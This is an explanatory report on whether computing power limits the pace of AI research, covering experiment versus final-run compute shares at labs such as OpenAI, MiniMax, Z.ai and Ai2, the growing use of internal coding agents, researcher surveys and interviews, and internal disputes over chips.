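# Is AI research limited by computing power? Experiments, chip supply and the pace of progress

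## What does it mean to say that compute limits AI research?

AI research is largely experimental. The frontier labs, which are the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), find better training methods by testing changes and measuring the results. Every trial uses computing power, or "compute". Chips are expensive, and the largest data centres take about two years to build. Many researchers and forecasters conclude that compute limits the pace of AI research more than ideas or staff do. Others argue that more or better research labour, from people or AI, can make up for much of the missing compute. The dispute matters for predicting how fast AI will improve once AI systems do most of the research on their own successors, because labs may then be able to add research labour much faster than chips.

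### Training, chips and clusters

A modern AI model is a neural network: layers of simple connected units, with a number, the weight, for the strength of each connection. Training sets the weights. When the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training (pre-training) runs through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. It takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematical problems. Training compute grows with the size of the model because bigger networks need more data, as the policy expert Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the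 AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units, both of which do many calculations in parallel. A cluster is a large number of these chips wired together to share a job. Researchers count compute either in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips multiplied by time, and the speed of the chip converts one into the other. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 100,000 chips perform about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations a day and need roughly a month to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed that total by the end of 2025.

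Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into a standard unit, the Nvidia H100. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A lab's total can be larger than any one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. So a frontier lab can easily find the compute for one run of that size. The harder question is how many trials it can run and how large each has to be.

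### Two routes to a better model

A lab can put more compute into training or get more from the compute it has. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, through more chips, longer runs and better hardware.

The other route is higher algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles efficiency. One of the paper's measures is the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-5 is a rougher example, since it scores higher than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Despite the name, algorithmic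 efficiency also rises when labs train on better data, and a February 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI argues that data may account for most of the gain.

Multiplying the two routes together gives effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{algorithmic efficiency} \times \text{training compute}$$

Here efficiency is relative to some earlier date. A lab that triples its training compute and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute, so its new model should match one trained with the old methods on six times the original compute. The same essay's best guess is that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. With training compute rising fivefold a year, effective compute would grow about fiftyfold a year, or from tenfold to 250-fold across that range. The middle figure is only a rough guide because the underlying data are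 thin, and the essay itself calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

The formula also wrongly treats the two routes as fully separate, because some methods help more at larger scale. The essay describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the network design behind most leading models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. A team that ran only the smaller comparison would have seen about a quarter of the advantage measured with thirty times more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements to language models also help more at larger scale. Some of what is measured as algorithmic progress may therefore come from labs running a few good ideas at ever larger scale.

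The search for efficiency itself uses compute, because labs need large trials to find out whether a method scales well. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, this is why most of their compute spending goes to experiments. A lab's research compute, meaning everything it uses to develop models rather than serve customers, has three uses. Experiment compute goes into trial runs that guide later work. Final-run compute trains the model that the lab releases. Agent compute runs the AI systems that write code or do research inside the company. Since a lab can usually move chips between these uses, a shortage in one can leave less compute for the others.

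### When an input is a binding constraint

An input is a binding constraint if increasing it raises output while increasing the other inputs has little effect. Which input is the constraint can easily change.

If a lab has 10,000 chips for experiments and each test takes 100 chips for two days, the lab can run 100 tests at a time and complete 50 a day on average. If each test takes 1,000 chips for ten days, the lab can run only ten at a time and complete one a day on average. The larger test uses 10,000 chip-days, compared with 200 for the smaller one.

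Now suppose the lab employs 25 researchers, each able to design one test and interpret one result per day. If the tests are small, the researchers keep only half the cluster busy. Doubling the staff would double the number of results, but doubling the chips would change nothing, so people are the binding constraint. With the same staff and chips but large tests, the cluster can run only one of the 25 tests the researchers design each day. Compute is then the binding constraint, because a second cluster would double the output, while extra staff would only lengthen the queue.

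The length of each test matters as well as the number a lab can run. If a large test takes ten days, a researcher who must see its result before designing the next can complete about 36 in a year, however many other tests run alongside. Spreading each test over the whole cluster could at best cut the wait to one day, but the lab would still complete only one test a day.

As OpenAI pointed out in 2020, more efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments for the same time and money, somewhat as extra compute would. If a new method halves the compute a test needs, the lab in the example completes two large tests a day. But labs also use these gains to build bigger models, and a trial that was large last year may be a poor guide to next year's system. A near-frontier experiment is one large enough, relative to the lab's biggest models, for its result to carry over to them. If such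 an experiment must occupy a tenth of the cluster for ten days, the lab completes one a day whether it has 10,000 chips or ten million. Whether researchers need trials that grow in step with their largest models is one of the main points in dispute.

Most real cases are less stark. Researchers who are short of chips can plan tests more carefully, stop failing ones early and make their code faster. Researchers with chips to spare can run trials they would otherwise have skipped. Compute and labour then both matter, and the useful measure is elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Suppose a lab's elasticity of research output is 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for labour. Doubling compute raises output about 1.5 times, and doubling labour raises it about 1.3 times. Compute matters more in this lab, but it is not a binding constraint, because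 extra people still help a good deal. Much of the confusion arises because people use "bottleneck" both for a binding constraint and for an input that only matters more than the others.

### Three different claims

The claim that compute limits AI research can mean any of three things, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that extra compute would speed up research today more than extra staff would. Comparing the two requires a common measure, such as dollars or percentages. A lab that divides its budget well moves money towards whichever input buys more progress per dollar, until the last dollar spent on chips buys about as much as the last dollar spent on salaries. For such a lab, the claim can hold only in percentage terms, meaning that 10% more compute helps more than 10% more staff but also costs more. If the lab cannot buy all the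 chips it wants at the going price, an extra dollar's worth of compute would be worth more to it than an extra dollar of salaries. The relevant evidence is how labs divide their budgets and chips, and what their researchers report about their own work. This evidence describes present conditions and small changes from them.

A stronger claim is that no amount of extra labour achieves much if compute is fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the intuition behind this claim before arguing against it. The intuition is that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and past a certain point, having more brilliant AI systems to code new experiments makes no difference. If this is right, it would restrain a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster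 and faster without more hardware.

This does not follow from the claim about today. In the lab with elasticities of 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for labour, compute is the more valuable input at the margin. Yet if those elasticities held at every scale, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 16 times faster with no new chips. By contrast, the lab that runs small tests would gain more from extra staff than from extra chips until it reached 50 tests a day, after which further hiring would not help.

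Evidence about large increases in labour is scarcer because no lab has yet had a thousand times its usual workforce. Researchers rely instead on formal models and on estimates of how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Labour and compute looked highly substitutable in the version that measured compute directly, and strongly complementary in the version that counted near-frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Estimates from other industries do not help much either because, according to Forethought, they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold.

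AI labour also needs chips, so a lab with a fixed number of them may have to give up some experiments to run more artificial researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models copies of an AI system doing research on a fixed stock of hardware. In that paper, "effective compute" means the research work the hardware supplies, which differs from the meaning given above.

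The remaining claim is that, over years and across whole industries, the supply of chips sets the pace of AI progress. This depends more on growth rates than on the position of any one lab. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute. Labs can grow their compute faster than the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top labs together probably used under half. But a group with half the world's compute can at most double its share. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that slower growth in a lab's stock of chips will make experiments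 harder to run, then slow the growth of training runs, and so slow AI progress.

Chip supply could limit the long-run pace of AI progress even if experiments needed hardly any compute, because final training runs would still need it. But a single lab could be badly short of chips for several years without chip supply limiting the overall pace, if its rivals were increasing their share of the chips. The relevant evidence is chip production, construction times and the historical link between compute and capability. That link is hard to interpret because compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency have all grown quickly over the same years.

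## What do AI labs spend their computing power on?

AI labs spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Following one idea from its first test to a finished model helps show why.

### From a cheap test to the final run

Suppose a researcher suspects that the lab's next model would reason better if its training data contained more computer code. To test this with little computing power, she first trains a very small model on the new mixture and checks whether it does better than usual. If it does much worse, she can drop the idea within a day.

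If the result looks promising, she trains pairs of models that differ only in the share of code in their training data, so any difference in their scores should come from the code. She also repeats some runs from different random starting points, because scores vary even between runs with the same recipe.

Results from small models can still mislead, so she next trains a series of models of increasing size on both the old mixture and the new one. She plots performance against compute and extends both curves to the size of the planned model. Researchers call these fitted curves scaling laws. Fitting one well takes many training runs. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports more than 450, because its curves had to cover model size and the amount of text in each of two training stages. The models were small, so the project took only about 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour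 is one chip running for an hour).

If the new mixture still looks better on the curves, the lab does one or a few near-frontier runs as a last check. It may combine the mixture with other candidate changes in these runs, since two changes that each help alone can cancel out. If the mixture passes, the lab uses it in the final run. At that point the lab can no longer measure how much the extra code contributes, because it would have to train the whole model twice.

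Frontier labs do not publish how much computing power each step uses, but an academic project gives a sense of the proportions. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing data mixtures, lists the computing power its runs used at each model size. Model size is the number of weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which training text is split.

| Model size | Training text | GPU-hours per run | Cost relative to largest run | Runs | Total GPU-hours |
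|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 billion tokens | 0.2 | 0.01% | 3,072 | 700 |
| 60 million | 2 billion | 0.7 | 0.04% | 2,048 | 1,400 |
| 100 million | 3.2 billion | 1.7 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 1,800 |
| 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 | 14% | 30 | 7,000 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1,700 | 100% | 10 | 17,000 |

More than 6,000 small runs together used little more computing power than two of the largest. Including two further sets of runs, preliminary work and failed jobs, the project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, 30 times as many as one of its largest runs. The project aimed to compare methods rather than build a single best model, so this overall ratio may not hold for a commercial lab. The steep rise in computing power from one model size to the next should hold more widely, because bigger models need more operations per token as well as more data.

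### Why most ideas drop out

An idea has to pass every check to reach the final run. If there were four checks and half the ideas passed each one, only one in sixteen would reach it. The real pass rates are not public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which researchers have to design an improvement, write tests of model performance, build the software to try the change at scale, catch bugs and fit the change into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest.

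The most detailed public record of such failures comes from Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion weights that the Paris lab Kyutai developed over nine months. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 3,534 training runs. Of these, 1,472 (42%) produced models too poor to use, because of bugs, wrong settings or designs that did not work. Most of the failures used little compute, and only four took more than one GPU-year. Debugging and failed runs together used almost 14% of the project's compute. Design and tuning, including directions that Kyutai later abandoned, used 71%, and the final runs used less than 4%.

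Excluding the text model on which Kyutai built Moshi, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, and 19 runs of more than three GPU-years each used 30%. The percentages in the paper imply that the final pre-training run of the main speech model took about five GPU-years. Those 19 runs, which probably include the final one, therefore each used at least about 60% as much compute as the final run. Kyutai could run many trials at nearly full scale because the model was small. A company whose final run costs hundreds of millions of dollars can afford very few such trials and has to rely more on predictions from smaller models.

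New designs also need more trials than familiar ones. Moshi's text model had a standard design, and developing it took about 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final training run. The main speech model had a new design and took about 40 times as much as its final run.

An idea that passes early tests can still fail later, because the apparent gain may be noise, shrink as models grow or duplicate the benefit of another change. Ted Moskovitz, who leads the Science of Scaling team at Anthropic, says in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that "running a controlled experiment is hard" because too many variables change at once. His team also weighs the compute an experiment needs against its likely use, and an interesting question may not help the company's Claude models enough to justify the compute. Results that pass go to the people who decide on the big training runs,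 to reduce uncertainty before they commit the chips.

### How small a share the final runs take

In 2024, researchers still thought that the final training run made up a large part of the total compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, so the final run would account for at least a quarter of the total. Its evidence came from older models, such as GPT-3, and from Meta's computing infrastructure.

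Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI is much lower. It suggests that the final runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. Press reports of OpenAI's finances listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in all.

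Epoch AI then estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million in total, or 10% of the $5 billion. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the three low values gives about $130 million, and the three high values give about $1.2 billion.

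So the 10% could easily be 5% or 20%. The spending figures are also uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. But no plausible correction would make final training runs the main expense. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years instead of two, the share would be about 8%. GPT-4.5 would account for less than a quarter of the $5 billion even with the highest figure for that model.

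One company in one year could be an exception. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), published their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these totals with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs. For most models they began with the number of operations and converted it into dollars:

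$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. On chips with a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost about $12 million to $56 million.

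The central estimates for final training runs' share of research compute spending are 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the spending total still includes the research behind those models.

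Epoch AI concludes that MiniMax and Z.ai still had to spend on experiments, even though they could learn from the leading labs. A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI counted the GPU-hours they used to build their Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports a total of 8.34 million GPU-hours, with 82.2% used for development and 17.8% for final runs. The count excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different type of chip, used to generate artificial training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, estimates that training cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the 8.34 million GPU-hours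 would cost nearly $17 million.

Development's share of compute varied greatly by stage. In pre-training, development used about twice as much compute as the final runs. In the next stage, which covers data mixing and further training on selected text, it used almost 40 times as much as the final runs. The final runs in that stage were short, but the team tried many recipes. For an earlier generation of the institute's models, development had taken only about half of all compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing number of training stages, each with its own settings and data to test.

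| Developer or model | Period | Final runs' share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% | Estimated spending |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | Reported total, estimated final runs |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | Reported total, estimated final runs |
| Olmo 3 | Whole project | 17.8% | Measured GPU-hours |
| Moshi | Whole project | Under 4% | Measured GPU-hours |

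For the companies, the remainder covers experiments, generating artificial training data, and training large models that were never released. Final runs' share of spending also understates their share of operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often, as jobs crash or wait for one another, and an idle chip costs as much as a busy one. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a final run with 10% of the spending would perform about 18% of the operations. Denain and Wu make this point correctly. Morrison and colleagues cite it too, but wrongly conclude that counting operations would make the final runs' share even smaller.

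These ratios show how highly labs value experiments. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs in 2024 by cutting the rest of its research compute by a ninth. It evidently expected more from the other work, or could not wait for longer runs to finish. GPT-5, released the following year, probably had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. But a large budget for experiments does not prove that compute is what limits progress. A lab with too few good researchers might also run many experiments, because it could not tell in advance which ones were worth running.

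### AI agents now use the same chips

In 2026 running AI agents became a serious competing use of research chips. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the 9 July launch post for that family of models, reports that the share of the company's research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" grew 100-fold in six months. Inference means running a trained model, in this case to write code for OpenAI's own staff.

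OpenAI gave neither the starting share nor the current one. Since no share can exceed 100%, the starting share must have been 1% or less. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would have taken little computing power from experiments, while a rise from 0.3% to 30% would have given agents nearly a third of the chips. OpenAI also reported in the post that its internal use of agents, measured in tokens, rose about 22-fold. That figure may include staff outside research, and newer models may need more compute per token, so it need not match the growth in the share.

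The amounts no longer seem trivial. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Use of $600 a day comes to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The chips presumably cost OpenAI less, because customer prices normally include a margin. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In January the median researcher had used them only modestly.

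Agents also add to the demand for experiments. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT‑5.6 designed and ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that speeds up GPT‑5.6's output. In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its supply of compute also grew a lot over that period, so agents may not account for the whole increase. It expects that compute may limit progress more as agents remove other obstacles. A lab in that position has to choose between using new chips to run more agents and using them to run the experiments its agents have already proposed.

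Outsiders cannot yet see how labs make that choice. Cunningham and colleagues count the division of research spending between people, data, experiments and agents among the biggest unknowns in forecasting AI progress. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish audited breakdowns of their compute, perhaps every two weeks. Their "internal inference" category includes coding agents, performance tests and the practice answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good answers. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, generating these answers used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to that version. A lab could therefore report a lot of inference within its research budget without running any coding agents.

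Labs can readily move chips between projects. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on research with its Astra model, after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of that drop. Researchers had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect where staff compete for chips.

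### Research against customers

The same chips can usually serve customers as well. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion running its models for users, compared with the $5 billion for research. The $1.8 billion probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. Using press reports of Anthropic's training costs, revenue and profit margin, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and $2.7 billion on computing power for customers in 2025. Serving customers therefore made up about 40% of the total.

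Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its planned stock market listing (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. The 2025 and 2026 estimates rest on different kinds of evidence, so the apparent fall in the customers' share may not be real. But research clearly remained the larger use, even at a company with fast-growing sales.

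The trade-off is partly about timing. Serving customers earns money now, which the lab can use to buy or rent more chips later. Experiments earn nothing at first but may lead to a better model, which attracts customers and investment. A lab may have to turn customers away if it gives too much computing power to research, or have nothing better to sell them next year if it gives too little. Investors ease the conflict by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, but they cannot remove it while chips are scarce. In July 2026, OpenAI described a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models was growing faster than capacity.

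Serving models more cheaply also eases the conflict. OpenAI said in the same post that better low-level software, much of it written by GPT-5.6, had cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. Suppose a lab uses a third of its chips for customers and the rest for research. If it can serve the same customers with 20% fewer chips, it frees about 7% of its fleet, enough to increase research compute by 10%. In practice, lower costs may lead to lower prices and more use, which may take up the freed chips.

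Both companies have responded mainly by buying more compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher cost. Paying extra suggests that it could not get enough chips on ordinary terms and that it would have lost more money without them.

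## What do researchers say is holding them back?

Whether AI researchers name compute as their main obstacle depends heavily on where they work and how much of it they already use.

### A survey from before the boom

In the spring and summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI researchers in the United States. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, *Resource Democratization*, 2024). Of those who finished, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

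The respondents generally considered people more important than compute. Asked about the project that had contributed most to their field, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or researchers more often than for lack of compute.

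The importance ratings are weak evidence of a shortage, because a team with all the chips it wanted could still call compute extremely important. The budget question is more useful, since it shows where researchers thought extra money would help most. A lack of compute still affected many projects, and 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised one because of it in the previous two years. But 43% had never turned a project down for that reason.

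These findings are poor evidence about frontier labs today. Gelles and colleagues asked respondents how many GPU-hours their most compute-intensive project used. So few chose the highest option, "more than 500,000", that the researchers merged it with the category below. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, could supply 500,000 GPU-hours in 18 minutes. Researchers with few chips also tend to pick questions that don't need many. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

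The survey's heaviest users of compute worried more than other respondents about future access and changed their plans more often for lack of chips. They were also more likely to put compute first in their budgets, according to CSET's summary. The dispute about AI progress is mostly about researchers working on large general-purpose models. Gelles and colleagues accepted that compute was already limiting progress on those models, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers.

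### Five lab researchers and 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports anonymous interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, equally skilled but thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

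Each researcher estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and how long the company would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress. Dividing the ordinary time by the new time gives the speed-ups in the last two columns.

| Researcher | One past project | Three to five years of progress | Ten or more years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2 to 3 times |
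| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | No estimate |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | No estimate | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times | 5 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times, which leaves out Researcher 1's lowest answer. Even the top of the range is far below 900. Most of the five gave the same reason, that experiments would still take time to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more labour would not bring enormous gains. Another could list many promising changes to the network design, the training data and the numerical precision of the calculations, but would need compute to test each one.

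The researchers disagreed much more about how much extra labour could help them get out of the available compute. Researcher 5 thought the experimental part of a project would go 5% faster if no experiment ever had a bug, while Researchers 3 and 4 said it would go two to five times faster. Estimates of the speedup from running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold.

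The more hopeful interviewees gave several reasons. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so fast programmers could try many more of them. Automated researchers could read the entire literature and share ideas across the whole company. Experiments probably also vary widely in value, so choosing them better would find more of the few that matter. Some work needs little compute. One interviewee thought fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower job, was limited more by talent than by compute.

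The sceptics thought labs had already made most of these gains. One said that near-optimal experiment design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and another that labs already use their GPUs efficiently, especially for large runs. Teams also catch most bugs in small trials before starting large ones. Small trials can also miss a good idea. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

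The scenario is an imperfect test of the claim that extra labour achieves little when compute is fixed, because compute keeps growing in it and the copies take no chips away from experiments. Both conditions make the labour look more productive than it would be in a real lab. On the other hand, training compute grows no faster than before, so better algorithms would have to provide all of the speed-up. At the growth rates given earlier, tenfold a year for efficiency and fivefold for training compute, a threefold overall speed-up would require efficiency to double about 4.4 times as often as it does now. So even the middling answers imply a large effect on algorithms.

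Five people are too few to represent the labs, and Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. It thinks their views are most typical of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The five were also guessing about a kind of workforce that nobody had yet managed, well before agents were doing much of the coding at OpenAI.

### What researchers and executives have said in public

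The best-known statements against the view that computing power limits AI research come from people outside the largest labs. In a June 2025 interview, Mike Knoop, co-founder of the ARC Prize, a contest to build AI that can solve unfamiliar puzzles, argued that AI had become "idea-constrained". TBPN Digest's summary, *ARC Prize's Mike Knoop* (2025), reports that he thought the new reasoning models had improved strongly at mathematics and coding but much less at legal work.

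Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, made a broader version of the argument that November. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. Briefly's *OpenAI cofounder says scaling compute is not enough to advance AI* quotes him as saying that a hundred times more compute would make things "different, for sure", but he doubted that scale alone would be enough.

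Sutskever was criticising the habit of making models bigger with a known recipe, which mainly requires final-run compute. Someone could agree with him and still think that finding the next recipe will take many experiments. He also has a commercial reason to stress ideas. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion in total, less than OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 alone. Start-ups like his can give most of their chips to research because they have no customers to serve, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in January. But they may struggle to buy enough chips, because the established labs are bigger customers for Nvidia.

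OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has the opposite interest, since he is raising money for data centres. In February 2026, according to Frontier Voices' *Compute*, he repeated his old claim that nobody can build a frontier model for $10 million and called it "even more true now". He may well be right, but the claim is only about the minimum cost of building a frontier model, and it isn't evidence about what holds back a company that already spends billions.

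According to Lyall's *State of AI in 2026*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI and the author Sebastian Raschka argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that new ideas spread quickly between labs, so access to compute, money and good organisation decides who wins. This is compatible with Sutskever's view. If every lab learns of a breakthrough within months, ideas give no lab a lasting advantage, but the whole field may still be waiting for the next breakthrough.

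In 2026, an Anthropic researcher described themselves to the evaluation group METR as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" (quoted in Barlark, *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget*, 2026).

### Fights over chips

Disputes inside the labs are harder to dismiss as marketing. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, who then helped lead work on its Gemini models. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that less than two years later, Shazeer sent one of his teams a note saying that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and that he left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

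The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the cut helped drive him out. In his public statement, quoted by Quartz (2026), he praised his colleagues at Google and did not mention compute. He also left during a week of departures from several major labs, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

量子位's *硅谷AI现状*, a Chinese article about the same shortage, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move chips to projects he considers important. It also reports that Demis Hassabis had long been unhappy about how little compute his projects received, and that this partly influenced his decision to step down as head of Google DeepMind. Compute was at most one cause. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes a wider restructuring after model delays and a series of senior exits.

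These accounts show that teams compete for chips even at Google, which designs its own. But the chips that Shazeer's team lost went to another project, so this competition does not prove that compute limits Google's research as a whole. Researchers who ask for more compute know how it would help their own work, but they usually cannot see what the lab would give up to provide it.

Every team in a lab can complain about a lack of compute even when doubling the staff would help the lab as much as doubling its chips. Suppose a lab has ten equally good teams with 1,000 chips each, and each team's output rises with the square root of its chips. Any team that doubled its chips would produce 41% more, so all ten have good reason to ask. But if the lab gave one team another 1,000 chips, taken equally from the other nine, its total output would fall by 1%. Doubling the whole cluster would raise total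 output by 41%, and so would hiring ten more equally good teams and dividing the original chips among all twenty.

Teams normally do not pay for the chips they use either, so they have little reason to limit their requests, and queues form at labs of very different sizes. In October 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which is much smaller than Google, described its own system for rationing GPUs in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*. The scheduler uses time budgets and fair shares to favour high-impact research and shorten the wait.

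A company's sacrifices are better evidence of a computing shortage than one team's complaints, because companies do not usually close products or rely on rivals unless they badly need the computing power. In March 2026 OpenAI abruptly shut its video generator, Sora, to free scarce computing power, according to The Economist's *Silicon ceiling* (2026). In May Anthropic agreed to use about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer.

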